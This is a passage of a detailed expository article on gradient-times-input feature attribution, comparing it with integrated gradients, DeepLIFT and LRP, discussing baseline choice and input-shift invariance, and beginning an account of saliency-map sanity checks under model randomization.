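# Whether gradient-times-input attributions reflect the model or the input scale

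## Two questions an attribution score can answer

Gradient-times-input is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It scores every number in the network's input by multiplying that number by the rate at which the output changes when the number changes. Researchers use such scores to work out which pixels of a photograph, or which words of a film review, led to a particular prediction. This task is called feature attribution, and the result is usually a picture in which colours mark the scores at their places in the input. Critics of gradient-times-input argue that its pictures mostly reproduce the input and would look much the same for a network that had learned nothing. Defenders argue that multiplying by the input serves a purpose that the rate of change alone cannot.

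Attribution is difficult partly because it has no unique solution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an input with d values needs d scores, but there is only one prediction to divide among them, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. They add that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition. Anyone who designs a method must therefore first decide what the word means.

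### Scores, gradients and maps

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A program that classifies photographs receives each one as a long list of numbers. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 of them, one each for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, and in the simplest encoding 0 stands for black. A neural network turns this list into one output number for each class, and the program picks the class with the highest number. The network computes these outputs through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear step between layers. The multipliers are called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples.

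These raw class scores, or logits, can have any size and either sign. Most classifiers then use a function called softmax to turn them into probabilities that add up to 1. An explanation of the score can differ from an explanation of the probability, because the probability of "rooster" can rise either when the score for "rooster" goes up or when the score for "duck" goes down. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw scores to generate images typical of a class. They also tried the probabilities, but the pictures were less distinct.

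S is the score of the chosen class, and xᵢ is one input value. The gradient for xᵢ is the derivative of S with respect to xᵢ, evaluated at the input being explained. If the gradient is 3, raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises S by about 0.03. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all 12,288 input values. In a linear model the gradient is the same at every input, but in a network it usually depends on the input. For example, if S = x₁² + 3x₂, the gradient for x₁ is 4 when x₁ is 2 and 1 when x₁ is 0.5.

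A saliency map displays such numbers as a picture. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They started with a linear model, where they took the size of each pixel's weight as its importance, then applied the same idea to a network by treating it as linear near the image. At each pixel they ignored the signs of the three colour gradients and kept the largest magnitude. A bright spot in the map therefore marks a place where a small change would move the score a lot. The maps roughly locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues used them as the starting point for a program that separates regions by colour, and entered the result in a 2013 object-locating competition. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though their network had been trained only on the names of objects, not their positions. The colour program also used the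 photograph itself, so the result isn't due to the gradient alone.

A signed map keeps the plus and minus signs, often shown in red and blue, while an absolute map shows only magnitudes. Which is better depends on the data. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that the strokes in a standard collection of handwritten digits are always white, so a positive gradient consistently means that more brightness here makes the image more like this digit. On ordinary photographs, they found absolute maps clearer. They suggest this is because the gradient would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, although both gradients point at the ball. However, an absolute map cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, so Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left the absolute saliency map out of their comparison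 of methods in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

### Where the product came from

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, reported that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improved saliency maps. The paper was mainly about a different method, DeepLIFT, and used the product as a baseline to outperform. Its evidence for the improvement was a figure showing a few small photographs, each with the absolute gradient next to the positive part of the product. That comparison changes two things at once, since the second map is multiplied by the input and also has its negative scores removed. The improvement was also judged by eye.

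Shrikumar and colleagues interpreted the product as an estimate of how far the output score would fall if the input value were set to zero. Setting xᵢ to zero changes it by −xᵢ, so at a slope of gᵢ the output changes by about −xᵢ·gᵢ, which is a fall of about xᵢ·gᵢ. They also showed that an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, is equivalent to gradient-times-input in many networks. That technique distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit passed forward. Its basic rule reduces to gradient-times-input when the nonlinear steps are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the constant terms.

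Ancona and colleagues later wrote that gradient-times-input was proposed as a way to make attribution maps sharper. Smilkov and colleagues agreed that the multiplication gives simpler and crisper pictures, but found it unclear how much of the crispness comes from the original photograph. An edge between black and white in the input can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

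With DNA, by contrast, multiplying by the input adds almost nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues encoded each position in a sequence as four numbers, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. Multiplying by the input therefore keeps the gradient for the letter present and removes the other three. They trained a network to recognize sequences containing two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, and gradient-times-input missed GATA. The gradient must have caused the miss, because the multiplier was 1 for every letter present.

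Setting a value to zero removes it only if zero represents absence. The input chosen to represent absence is called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people who blame a cause always compare the outcome with one in which the cause is absent, and they propose a black image as a natural baseline for object recognition. With a nonzero baseline, the multiplier changes from xᵢ to xᵢ minus the baseline value. Their method, integrated gradients, multiplies this difference by an average of the gradients between baseline and input. The scores then add up exactly to the difference in output between the two, a property called completeness.

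The baseline limits what the product can highlight. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is 0, the product can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network identifies the ball correctly, because every pixel of the ball gets a score of zero whatever its gradient.

### The next dollar and the present capital

Ancona and colleagues defend the multiplication with an example that needs no images. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

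C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The gradients are 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. They hold for any investor, so a further dollar is always worth more in the second. Suppose an investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 105,000 dollars for the first and 10,000 for the second, which add up to the predicted capital of 115,000. (The paper prints the second figure as 1'000, a slip, since its own total requires 10,000.) The first investment now ranks higher, with 91% of the total.

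Both rankings are valid. An investor deciding where to put money should look at the gradient, while an accountant explaining where the 115,000 dollars come from should look at the product. The accountant would be wrong to name the second investment as the main source.

Researchers differ in the same way over how to read a linear model. Simonyan and colleagues took the size of a pixel's weight as its importance, while Smilkov and colleagues considered it sensible to call the weight times the pixel value its contribution to the score. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that practitioners regularly inspect these products when they debug linear models, and they regard the gradient as the natural substitute for the coefficient in a network. *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the documentation for the attribution library Captum, also bases its description of the method on this linear intuition.

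For images the two questions are easier to confuse. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) discusses a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers, which a network classifies correctly. A gradient map marks the pixels where a change would make the image more or less rooster-like to the network. It can mark the flowers, because repainting them to restore the hidden parts of the bird would most probably raise the score, even though the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the example of a car detector, where the gradient answers "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than the more basic "what makes this image a car?" Answering the second question means dividing the score itself among the pixels, and gradient-times-input is one attempt to do that.

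Another advantage of the product in the investment example is that it doesn't depend on the units. Suppose the investor records the first investment in thousands of dollars. Its gradient becomes 1,050, which exceeds the second investment's gradient of 10, although the investments themselves haven't changed. The product stays at 105,000 because the input shrinks by the same factor as the gradient grows. Pixels mostly share one scale, so this matters less for photographs than for a table that mixes ages, incomes and blood pressures.

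### Local, global and marginal

Ancona and colleagues call the two kinds of score local and global. A local attribution describes how the output responds to infinitesimal changes around the input, and a global one describes the "marginal effect" of a feature on the output relative to a baseline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, call integrated gradients local without the multiplier and global with it. Captum's reference page for *Integrated Gradients* uses the same names and documents a switch that removes the multiplier, which turns a global attribution into a local one. By default, the multiplier is on and the baseline is zero.

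These names are awkward. Many researchers use "local" and "global" differently. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), for example, calls a method local if it explains one prediction and global if it explains the model as a whole. In that sense, the gradient and the product are both local. Integrated gradients without the multiplier fits badly even under the earlier definition of local, because it averages gradients over the whole line from the baseline to the input, which may extend far from the input. "Marginal effect" is also misleading for anyone who has studied economics, where a marginal quantity is what one more unit brings, in other words the derivative.

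From here on, *marginal attribution* means a score without the input multiplier, which gives the change in output per unit change in the input. *Input-scaled attribution* means a score with the multiplier, which estimates what the input value contributes relative to a baseline.

| | Marginal attribution | Input-scaled attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest form | gradient | gradient-times-input |
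| First investment | 1.05 | 105,000 |
| Second investment | 10 | 10,000 |
| Use in the example | placing the next dollar | accounting for the present capital |
| Name in Ancona and colleagues | local | global |

### What the two sides disagree about

An input-scaled attribution has to change with the input. If the investor had put 1,000 dollars into the first investment and 100,000 into the second, the scores would be 1,050 and 1,000,000, and an accurate account of the capital would have to show this reversal even though the model is the same. So a map's resemblance to its input doesn't prove that the map is defective. Ancona and colleagues go further and argue that people usually want an explanation to show the effect of a feature's presence, which input-scaled scores are meant to measure.

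But someone who wants to know what the model has learned can learn very little from the scores. If the investments stay at 100,000 and 1,000 dollars while the coefficients vary, the first investment ranks higher unless the second coefficient is more than 100 times the first. Coefficients of 1.05 and 10, 1.05 and 90, or 7 and 0.2 all produce the same ranking. Dividing the exact scores by the exact amounts would recover the coefficients, but nobody can do that by eye for thousands of pixels in a heatmap. Kokhlikyan and colleagues object that the multiplier does not depend on the model's parameters, and they blame it for some image maps keeping their appearance after the network's weights are replaced with random ones. Nielsen and colleagues also describe the input as a filter independent of the model, but they count this as a possible benefit because the filter may reduce noise.

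The two sides can therefore agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about a given map. The order of the scores depends on how widely the input values vary compared with the gradients. The two investments differ by a factor of 100 and their coefficients by a factor of less than 10, so the amounts determine the order. In the DNA sequences, every letter present has the value 1, so the gradient alone determines the order.

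## What multiplying by the input adds to the gradient

In the investment example, the two products add up to the predicted capital. The products add up exactly to the output in any linear model without a constant term, and also in neural networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as their nonlinear step and have no biases. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A bias is a constant added before a nonlinear step, and most networks have them.

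### When the products add up to the output

Doubling a number before a ReLU doubles the result, because a positive number stays positive and a negative number still gives 0. Weighted sums double too. So in a ReLU network f without biases, multiplying every input value by a positive number λ multiplies the output by λ:

f(λx) = λ·f(x)

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, derive completeness from this equation by differentiating both sides with respect to λ. The right side gives f(x). On the left, each input value λxᵢ grows at the rate xᵢ, so the derivative is the sum of every xᵢ times its gradient at λx. Setting λ to 1 gives

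x₁·g₁ + x₂·g₂ + … = f(x)

where gᵢ is the gradient for xᵢ. An all-zero input produces an output of 0 in such a network, so this is completeness with a baseline of zeros.

A network with two ReLUs makes the guarantee and its limits concrete:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

When both inputs are 1, the two ReLUs receive 1 and 2, and the output is 3. The gradient for x₁ is 2 + 1 = 3, and the gradient for x₂ is −1 + 1 = 0. Multiplying the gradients by inputs of 1 doesn't change them, so the scores are 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

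Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 1, a drop of 2, although the score for x₁ is 3. The gradient is 3 only while x₁ is above 0.5. Below that value, 2x₁ − x₂ is negative, so one ReLU switches off and the slope drops to 1. The output therefore falls by 1.5 as x₁ goes from 1 to 0.5, and by another 0.5 as x₁ goes to 0. Only setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output by the full 3. Completeness is therefore about removing all the inputs together, and a single score need not equal the effect of removing that input alone.

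Ancona and colleagues show that this single removal effect is also a product of the input value and a gradient, but the gradient is averaged as that input goes from 0 to its actual value, with the other inputs fixed. In the example, the gradient for x₁ is 3 over half of that range and 1 over the other half, so the average is 2. Gradient-times-input uses only the gradient at the actual value.

Completeness gives attribution scores the same unit as the model's output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes it as the property that gives a score's magnitude and sign their meaning. A score of 3 stands for 3 points of output, and a negative score stands for points lost. Gradients have no total that they must add up to. Completeness does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example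 of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, evaluated at 1 and 3 with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, while Shapley-Shubik, a method from the economics of cost sharing, assigns half to each. Both divisions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them somewhat subjective.

### Biases and flat stretches

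A bias can keep the products of gradient and input from summing to the model's output. For example, the function ReLU(x − 1) has a bias of −1. At x = 2 its output is 1 and its gradient is 1, so the product is 2. A complete score would be 1, because the output at x = 0 is 0. The same happens in larger ReLU networks, because around almost any input they equal a linear function plus a constant that comes from the biases. The products account only for the linear part, so their sum differs from the output by that constant.

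It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Gupta and Arora tested one randomly selected image on VGG-19, a network with biases that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They compared the sum of the products with the raw class score for different classes and found a roughly linear relationship, though they say that theory for it is lacking. A linear relationship is enough to compare one class with another, but the products need not add up to the class score, since the line can have any slope. One image is also weak evidence for a general rule.

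Flat stretches of a function cause a more serious error. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so multiplying it by the input still gives 0, although only x could have raised the output. Researchers call this saturation.

Saturation also occurs in real classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of the image classifier Inception V4 for a series of blends between a baseline and a photograph. The output for the correct class rises early in the series, when the photograph is still faint, and then quickly flattens. A gradient taken at the full photograph is therefore measured on the flat part of the curve.

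Integrated gradients corrects both errors by averaging the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 for x between 0 and 1, and 0 for x between 1 and 2, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the input of 2 gives a score of 1. For ReLU(x − 1), the gradient is 0 and then 1, so the average and score are the same. Both scores equal the actual change in output.

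The proof that the attributions always add up to the change in output also explains the multiplier. If every input moves at a constant speed from its baseline value to its actual value in one unit of time, the speed of input i is xᵢ minus its baseline value. By the chain rule, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of each input's speed times its gradient. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change in output, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The multiplier is therefore the distance each input moves. If two pixels have the same average gradient, and one brightens by 0.9 while the other brightens by 0.1, the first contributes nine times as much to the change. Without the multiplier, the averaged gradients would not generally add up to the change in output.

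A computer can sample the gradient at only a finite number of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is off. They needed 100 to 1,000 points for a translation system. In a ReLU network without biases, one point is enough if the baseline is zero, because scaling the input up or down doesn't switch any ReLU on or off. The gradient is therefore the same all along the line, and integrated gradients equals gradient-times-input.

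*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the error in gradient-times-input for smooth functions. It approximates the change in output by a Taylor expansion, a sum of terms in rising powers of the distance between input and baseline. The first-order term is the gradient times that distance, and gradient-times-input keeps only this term, with a baseline of zero. For S = x₁² + 3x₂ at x₁ = 2, the gradient for x₁ is 4 and the product is 8, but x₁² adds only 4 to the output. The second-order term, −4, corrects the difference. Deng and colleagues also have to divide terms that involve several inputs among those inputs, and a single gradient does not determine how.

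### Four methods with one form

Integrated gradients is one of several methods that keep the multiplier but change the gradient. An input affects the output along many routes through the network, each running through a series of weights and nonlinear steps. The chain rule computes the ordinary gradient by multiplying the weights and slopes along each route and adding the products. Ancona and colleagues showed that two other methods do the same calculation but replace the slope at each nonlinear step with a different number.

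One is ε-LRP, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation with a small constant ε that keeps its divisions stable. The other is DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, which compares each unit's activity at the input with its activity at the baseline. In the table, z is the value passed to a nonlinear function h, and z₀ is that value at the baseline.

| Method | Multiplier | Factor at each nonlinear step |
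|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | input | slope of h at z |
| ε-LRP | input | h(z) / z |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | input minus baseline | (h(z) − h(z₀)) / (z − z₀) |
| Integrated gradients | input minus baseline | slope of h, with the whole gradient averaged along the line |

Ancona and colleagues prove the entry for ε-LRP as their Proposition 1 and the entry for DeepLIFT as Proposition 2. In Proposition 3, they show when the methods coincide. ε-LRP is the same as gradient-times-input in a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, because h(z)/z and the slope of a ReLU are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. ε-LRP is also the same as DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinear step maps 0 to 0, because z₀ and h(z₀) are then 0 throughout.

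The condition h(0) = 0 matters because without it, the ratio h(z)/z becomes huge near zero. The sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, gives 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01, its slope is about 0.25, but h(z)/z is about 50. Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, has the same problem because it gives 0.69 at zero. On networks with these two functions, Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP concentrated its scores on a few features and didn't produce meaningful attributions. They suspect that the huge ratios are the cause. The tanh function avoids this problem because it passes through zero. Its ratio at z = 2 is 0.48, which is the average slope between 0 and 2, while its slope at z = 2 is only 0.07. With tanh, ε-LRP therefore handles saturation better than the plain gradient does.

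DeepLIFT also uses average slopes, but it needs only one backward pass, where integrated gradients needs dozens. In tests by Ancona and colleagues, its attributions were usually very close to those of integrated gradients. It failed on networks that multiply signals, such as LSTMs, which process text word by word and use multiplication to control what they store.

Their example is the function ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂). At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the output is 4, and at a baseline of zeros it is 0. Integrated gradients gives scores of 8/3 and 4/3, which add up to 4. The table's formula for DeepLIFT gives 4 to each input, a total of 8. The formula leaves the gradient of the multiplication unchanged, so each factor receives the entire product as its score.

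Sundararajan and colleagues raise another objection to DeepLIFT: two networks with the same output for every possible input can receive different scores. Their example compares these two:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. Integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for either network. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for one and 2 and −1 for the other, because the constant 1 appears in a different place in each network. Gradient-times-input gives 3 and −1 for both, but these scores add up to 2 rather than 1. Sundararajan and colleagues report that layer-wise relevance propagation, like DeepLIFT, can give different scores to equivalent networks. This can't happen with ε-LRP in the form given in the table if all the nonlinear steps are ReLUs, because its scores then equal those of gradient-times-input.

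All four methods include the multiplier. Changing the gradient can fix saturation or attributions that don't sum to the expected total, but it doesn't remove what the multiplier adds to the map.

### Changing the unit and moving the zero

A scale's unit and zero point are both arbitrary. Changing the unit changes the gradient but not its product with the input, while moving the zero point changes the product but not the gradient. Suppose a model adds 3 points to its output for each degree Celsius above freezing, so that its output at 20 °C is 60. An engineer can rewrite the model for other temperature scales without altering any output.

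| Scale | Input | Gradient | Gradient-times-input | Score with freezing point as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees Celsius | 20 | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Tenths of a degree Celsius | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 60 |
| Kelvins | 293.15 | 3 | 879.45 | 60 |
| Degrees Fahrenheit | 68 | 1.67 | 113.33 | 60 |

Going from degrees to tenths of a degree changes the unit but not the zero point, so the product stays at 60, just as it stayed the same when the investor switched to thousands of dollars. Going from Celsius to kelvins keeps the size of the unit but moves the zero point. The gradient stays at 3, but the product becomes almost fifteen times as large, though the weather and the prediction are the same. Going from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes both the unit and the zero point, so the gradient and the product both change.

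The last column is constant because the baseline is the freezing point on every scale (0 °C, 273.15 K and 32 °F). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses Fahrenheit and Celsius to explain this property, called affine scale invariance. It holds for integrated gradients as long as the user converts the baseline along with the input and the model.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested how saliency maps change when zero represents white instead of black. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with black as 0 and white as 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, making black −1 and white 0, and built a second network for these images without retraining it. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w is its weights and b is its bias.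 Subtracting 1 from every pixel lowers this by the sum of the weights, so they added that sum to the bias. The later layers are identical, and both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%.

The two networks had identical gradient maps but different gradient-times-input maps. When a pixel with gradient g changes from x to x − 1, its score changes from x·g to x·g − g, so the new map is the old one minus the gradient map. In the original encoding, the black background scores 0 and only the strokes of the digit can have nonzero scores. After the shift, the white strokes score 0 and only the background and the grey edges of the strokes can have nonzero scores. Someone looking at the two maps would draw opposite conclusions about which part of the picture the network had used.

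Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros also gave different maps. With a black image as the baseline, the maps were the same, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value, which moved from 0 to −1 with the data. They then made this baseline fail too by adding a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusting the biases to cancel it. A uniform image of the lowest value no longer corresponded to a black image, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps.

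In a last demonstration, they chose the shift so that the map would show a particular picture. They took one digit and a drawing of a cat, and divided each pixel of the drawing by the gradient for that pixel. This gives the input values that gradient-times-input would turn into a cat, and the shift is the difference between these values and the digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. A cat then appeared in the maps for gradient-times-input and for integrated gradients with a zero or a black baseline. Of the attribution methods they tried, the only one that withstood the shift derives its reference point from the statistics of the training data.

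These experiments prove that an input-scaled map depends on where the data has its zero. Whether that is a fault depends on what the map is for. The score compares the input with a baseline, and a baseline of 0 means a black pixel in one encoding and a white pixel in the other. The maps for the two networks therefore used different reference images, and a user who shifted the baseline to match the encoding would get the same map from both. For the checkerboard, that means using a black image with the checkerboard added to it. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalizing the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods, but they want a solution that doesn't rely on correcting each case by hand. They rightly warn that a viewer can spot the distortion when a cat appears in an image map, but would probably miss an equivalent one in a map of sounds or words.

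The phrase "input scale" has two senses. In a table with mixed units, the scale is the unit of each column, and multiplying the gradient by the input cancels it. In a photograph, where the pixels share a unit, the scale is the brightness of each pixel relative to zero, and multiplying makes the score depend on it. Two pixels with the same gradient of 0.5 and brightness values of 0.9 and 0.1 get scores of 0.45 and 0.05. The network is equally sensitive to both pixels, and their scores differ only because their brightness differs.

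A figure in Gupta and Arora's paper shows the effects of both the input and the gradient. It contains gradient-times-input maps of a handwritten 3 for several of a digit classifier's ten output scores. The 3 is clearly visible in every map, including those for "7" and "5". A background encoded as 0 would be enough to cause this, since it leaves the same pixels blank for every class. But the colours differ between maps. In the map for "7", scores are positive for pixels that a 7 would share with the 3 and negative for pixels that a 7 wouldn't have. The outline comes from the input, but the stroke pixels all have the same sign there, so the signs along the outline come from the gradient.

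### Why an input at the baseline scores zero

An input value that equals its baseline has a multiplier of 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient, averaged or not. This happens with the black ball that Smilkov and colleagues describe, and with a digit in black ink on white paper. If black is 0, the ink scores 0 and the digit's whole score goes to the paper around it.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the same effect with integrated gradients. With a black baseline, the map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another colour, it leaves out the parts of that colour instead. In the article's medical example, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient's blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but it gets no share of the predicted risk when the baseline is all zeros.

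The blind spot also applies to values close to the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tested integrated gradients on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solution circles unpredictably around two lobes. With the average state as the baseline, the method assigned little importance to all three variables around the centre of the pattern. This is expected whatever the model does there, because the input hardly differs from the average.

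Defenders can reply that zero is the correct attribution for an input that has the same value in both of the cases being compared, because that input can't explain why the outputs differ. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* accepts that the method shouldn't highlight missing features, and that the baseline defines what "missing" means. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses the zeros to isolate the causes of a diagnosis. Its ideal baseline for a patient is a version of the same patient's data that gives a neutral prediction and differs only in the features that cause the diagnosis. All other features equal the baseline and score 0, so only the causes receive attribution. Such a baseline is hard to find because choosing it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the attribution is supposed to show.

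The killer whale and blood sugar examples are therefore arguments against particular baselines. The choice of baseline can determine whether a pixel receives any attribution. Suppose the score for "ball" falls by 2 for each unit of brightness at some pixel, and the pixel is black, with a value of 0. Against a black baseline, the pixel's attribution is (0 − 0)·(−2) = 0. Against a white baseline, it is (0 − 1)·(−2) = 2, so the dark pixel counts as evidence for the ball. The gradient is −2 in both cases, so a map of the gradient alone would show the pixel.

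The input encoding and baseline can determine which pixels are able to receive a nonzero score. Ancona and colleagues scaled their digits from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes and used a baseline of 0, which is mid-grey. Black pixels therefore had a multiplier of −1 and could receive a score. On a handwritten 0, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the ring. That space is plausible evidence for a 0, because a stroke there would suggest another digit, but with a black baseline its pixels would have scored zero.

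### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues say a baseline should contain no signal and give a network output near zero. The near-zero output lets the scores divide up the prediction itself rather than the difference between two predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that the baseline contains no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and traces of the alteration would then appear in the attribution map. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black partly for the map's appearance rather than its accuracy, because black may show edges more cleanly.

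For text, they recommend zeros for a different reason. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and no word corresponds to a list of zeros. But training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so zeros are a natural way to represent a word with no importance. Ancona and colleagues argue more generally that if a network has no biases and its nonlinear steps turn 0 into 0, an input of zeros gives an output of exactly 0 for every class. They report that the output is often close to 0 even with biases, but they still call the choice of zeros arbitrary. A network processes a pixel that happens to be 0 in the same way as one that someone has set to 0 to represent absence.

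Users can at least check whether the model's output is neutral at the baseline. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecular predictions, uses 14 networks that predict whether a molecule contains a pattern. All of them predict that the pattern is absent when every input is zero, and *WOMBAT* cites this to justify its all-zero baseline.

Zeros are harder to justify as a baseline in other fields. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) deals with tissue slides, where a separate network has already turned each patch into a list of numbers. Zeros in that list may stand for something unintended, and the average of the data leans towards the more common class. The paper instead uses patches from slides without a tumour as the baseline for slides with one. This changes the question from "why this score?" to "why tumour and not healthy tissue?", which is probably closer to what a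 pathologist wants to know. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that when there are many variables, an average often describes something that never occurs, though it also sees an advantage in an explicit baseline, because it makes the question clear.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternative baselines for photographs. One is the image that differs most from the input at every pixel, which removes the blind spot but contains a lot of information about the input. A blurred copy of the photograph represents missing information more intuitively, but it favours fine detail, since a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes under blurring. A baseline of random noise matches some pixels by chance and hides them, but averaging the scores over many random baselines reduces this effect. The baselines can also come from the training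 data, as in expected gradients. A black pixel then scores 0 against training images that are black at that position but not against the others, so no colour is hidden by every baseline. This approach takes more computation. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics in which averaging over baselines from ordinary background events gave more meaningful scores than a baseline of zeros.

One way to compare baselines is to remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the output falls. On 1,000 correctly classified photographs, training images and uniform noise did better as baselines than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The test has to define a missing pixel, and it may favour a baseline that uses the same definition.

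Recent measurements differ on how much the choice of baseline matters. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 photographs with a small classifier, ResNet18, and scored it with DiffID, for which higher is better. The score was 0.156 with the default baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, almost double the default. The paper's own method, which doesn't follow a straight line from baseline to input, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345.

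*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve baselines for another variant and found that their effects depended on the network, with no general pattern. On the image model EVA-02, five plain-colour baselines scored between 0.537 and 0.538 in a deletion test, where lower is better, while a baseline made by shuffling sections of the photograph scored 0.659. Neither study supports a single ranking of baselines for every model, but the ResNet18 figures are reason enough not to use a baseline of zeros by default.

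## What happened to the maps when the model was randomized

The input and baseline don't depend on what a network has learned, so training can affect an input-scaled map only through the gradient. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested how much attribution maps depend on training. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, recomputed the maps for the same images, and compared them with the originals. The dispute over gradient-times-input largely started with this experiment.

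A trained network differs from an untrained one of the same design only in its weights, so a map that is the same for both can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this. The parameter randomization test compares a trained network's maps with those it gives after some or all of its weights are randomized. The label randomization test compares the maps of a network trained on true labels with those of one trained on shuffled labels. In their example of CT scans, if an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

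### Destroying the weights layer by layer

For photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 93.9% of the test photographs. They also trained two kinds of small network on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. One was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image. The other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit receives the outputs of all units in the layer below. Test accuracy was 99.2% for the CNN and 98.7% for the MLP.

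The cascading version of the parameter test randomized the network's weights one layer at a time, from the layer that computes the class scores down to the first layer, and recomputed the maps after each step. Each layer stayed random as the test moved down, so the whole network was random by the end. Inception v3 took 17 steps, one per block of layers, and each step also reset the biases and the variables that normalize signals inside the block.

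The researchers also randomized one layer at a time, keeping the trained weights in all the others. This isolates the effect of each layer, which the cascade can't do because its effects accumulate across layers. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues inspected the maps by eye and compared them using four measures. Two of these are Spearman rank correlations, one computed on the signed maps and the other on their absolute values. Spearman's correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation.

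The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization can differ widely depending on whether the scores keep their signs. Suppose four pixels have scores of 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomization, and 4, 3, −2 and −1 afterwards. The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values, because the magnitudes are unchanged, but 0.2 for the signed scores.

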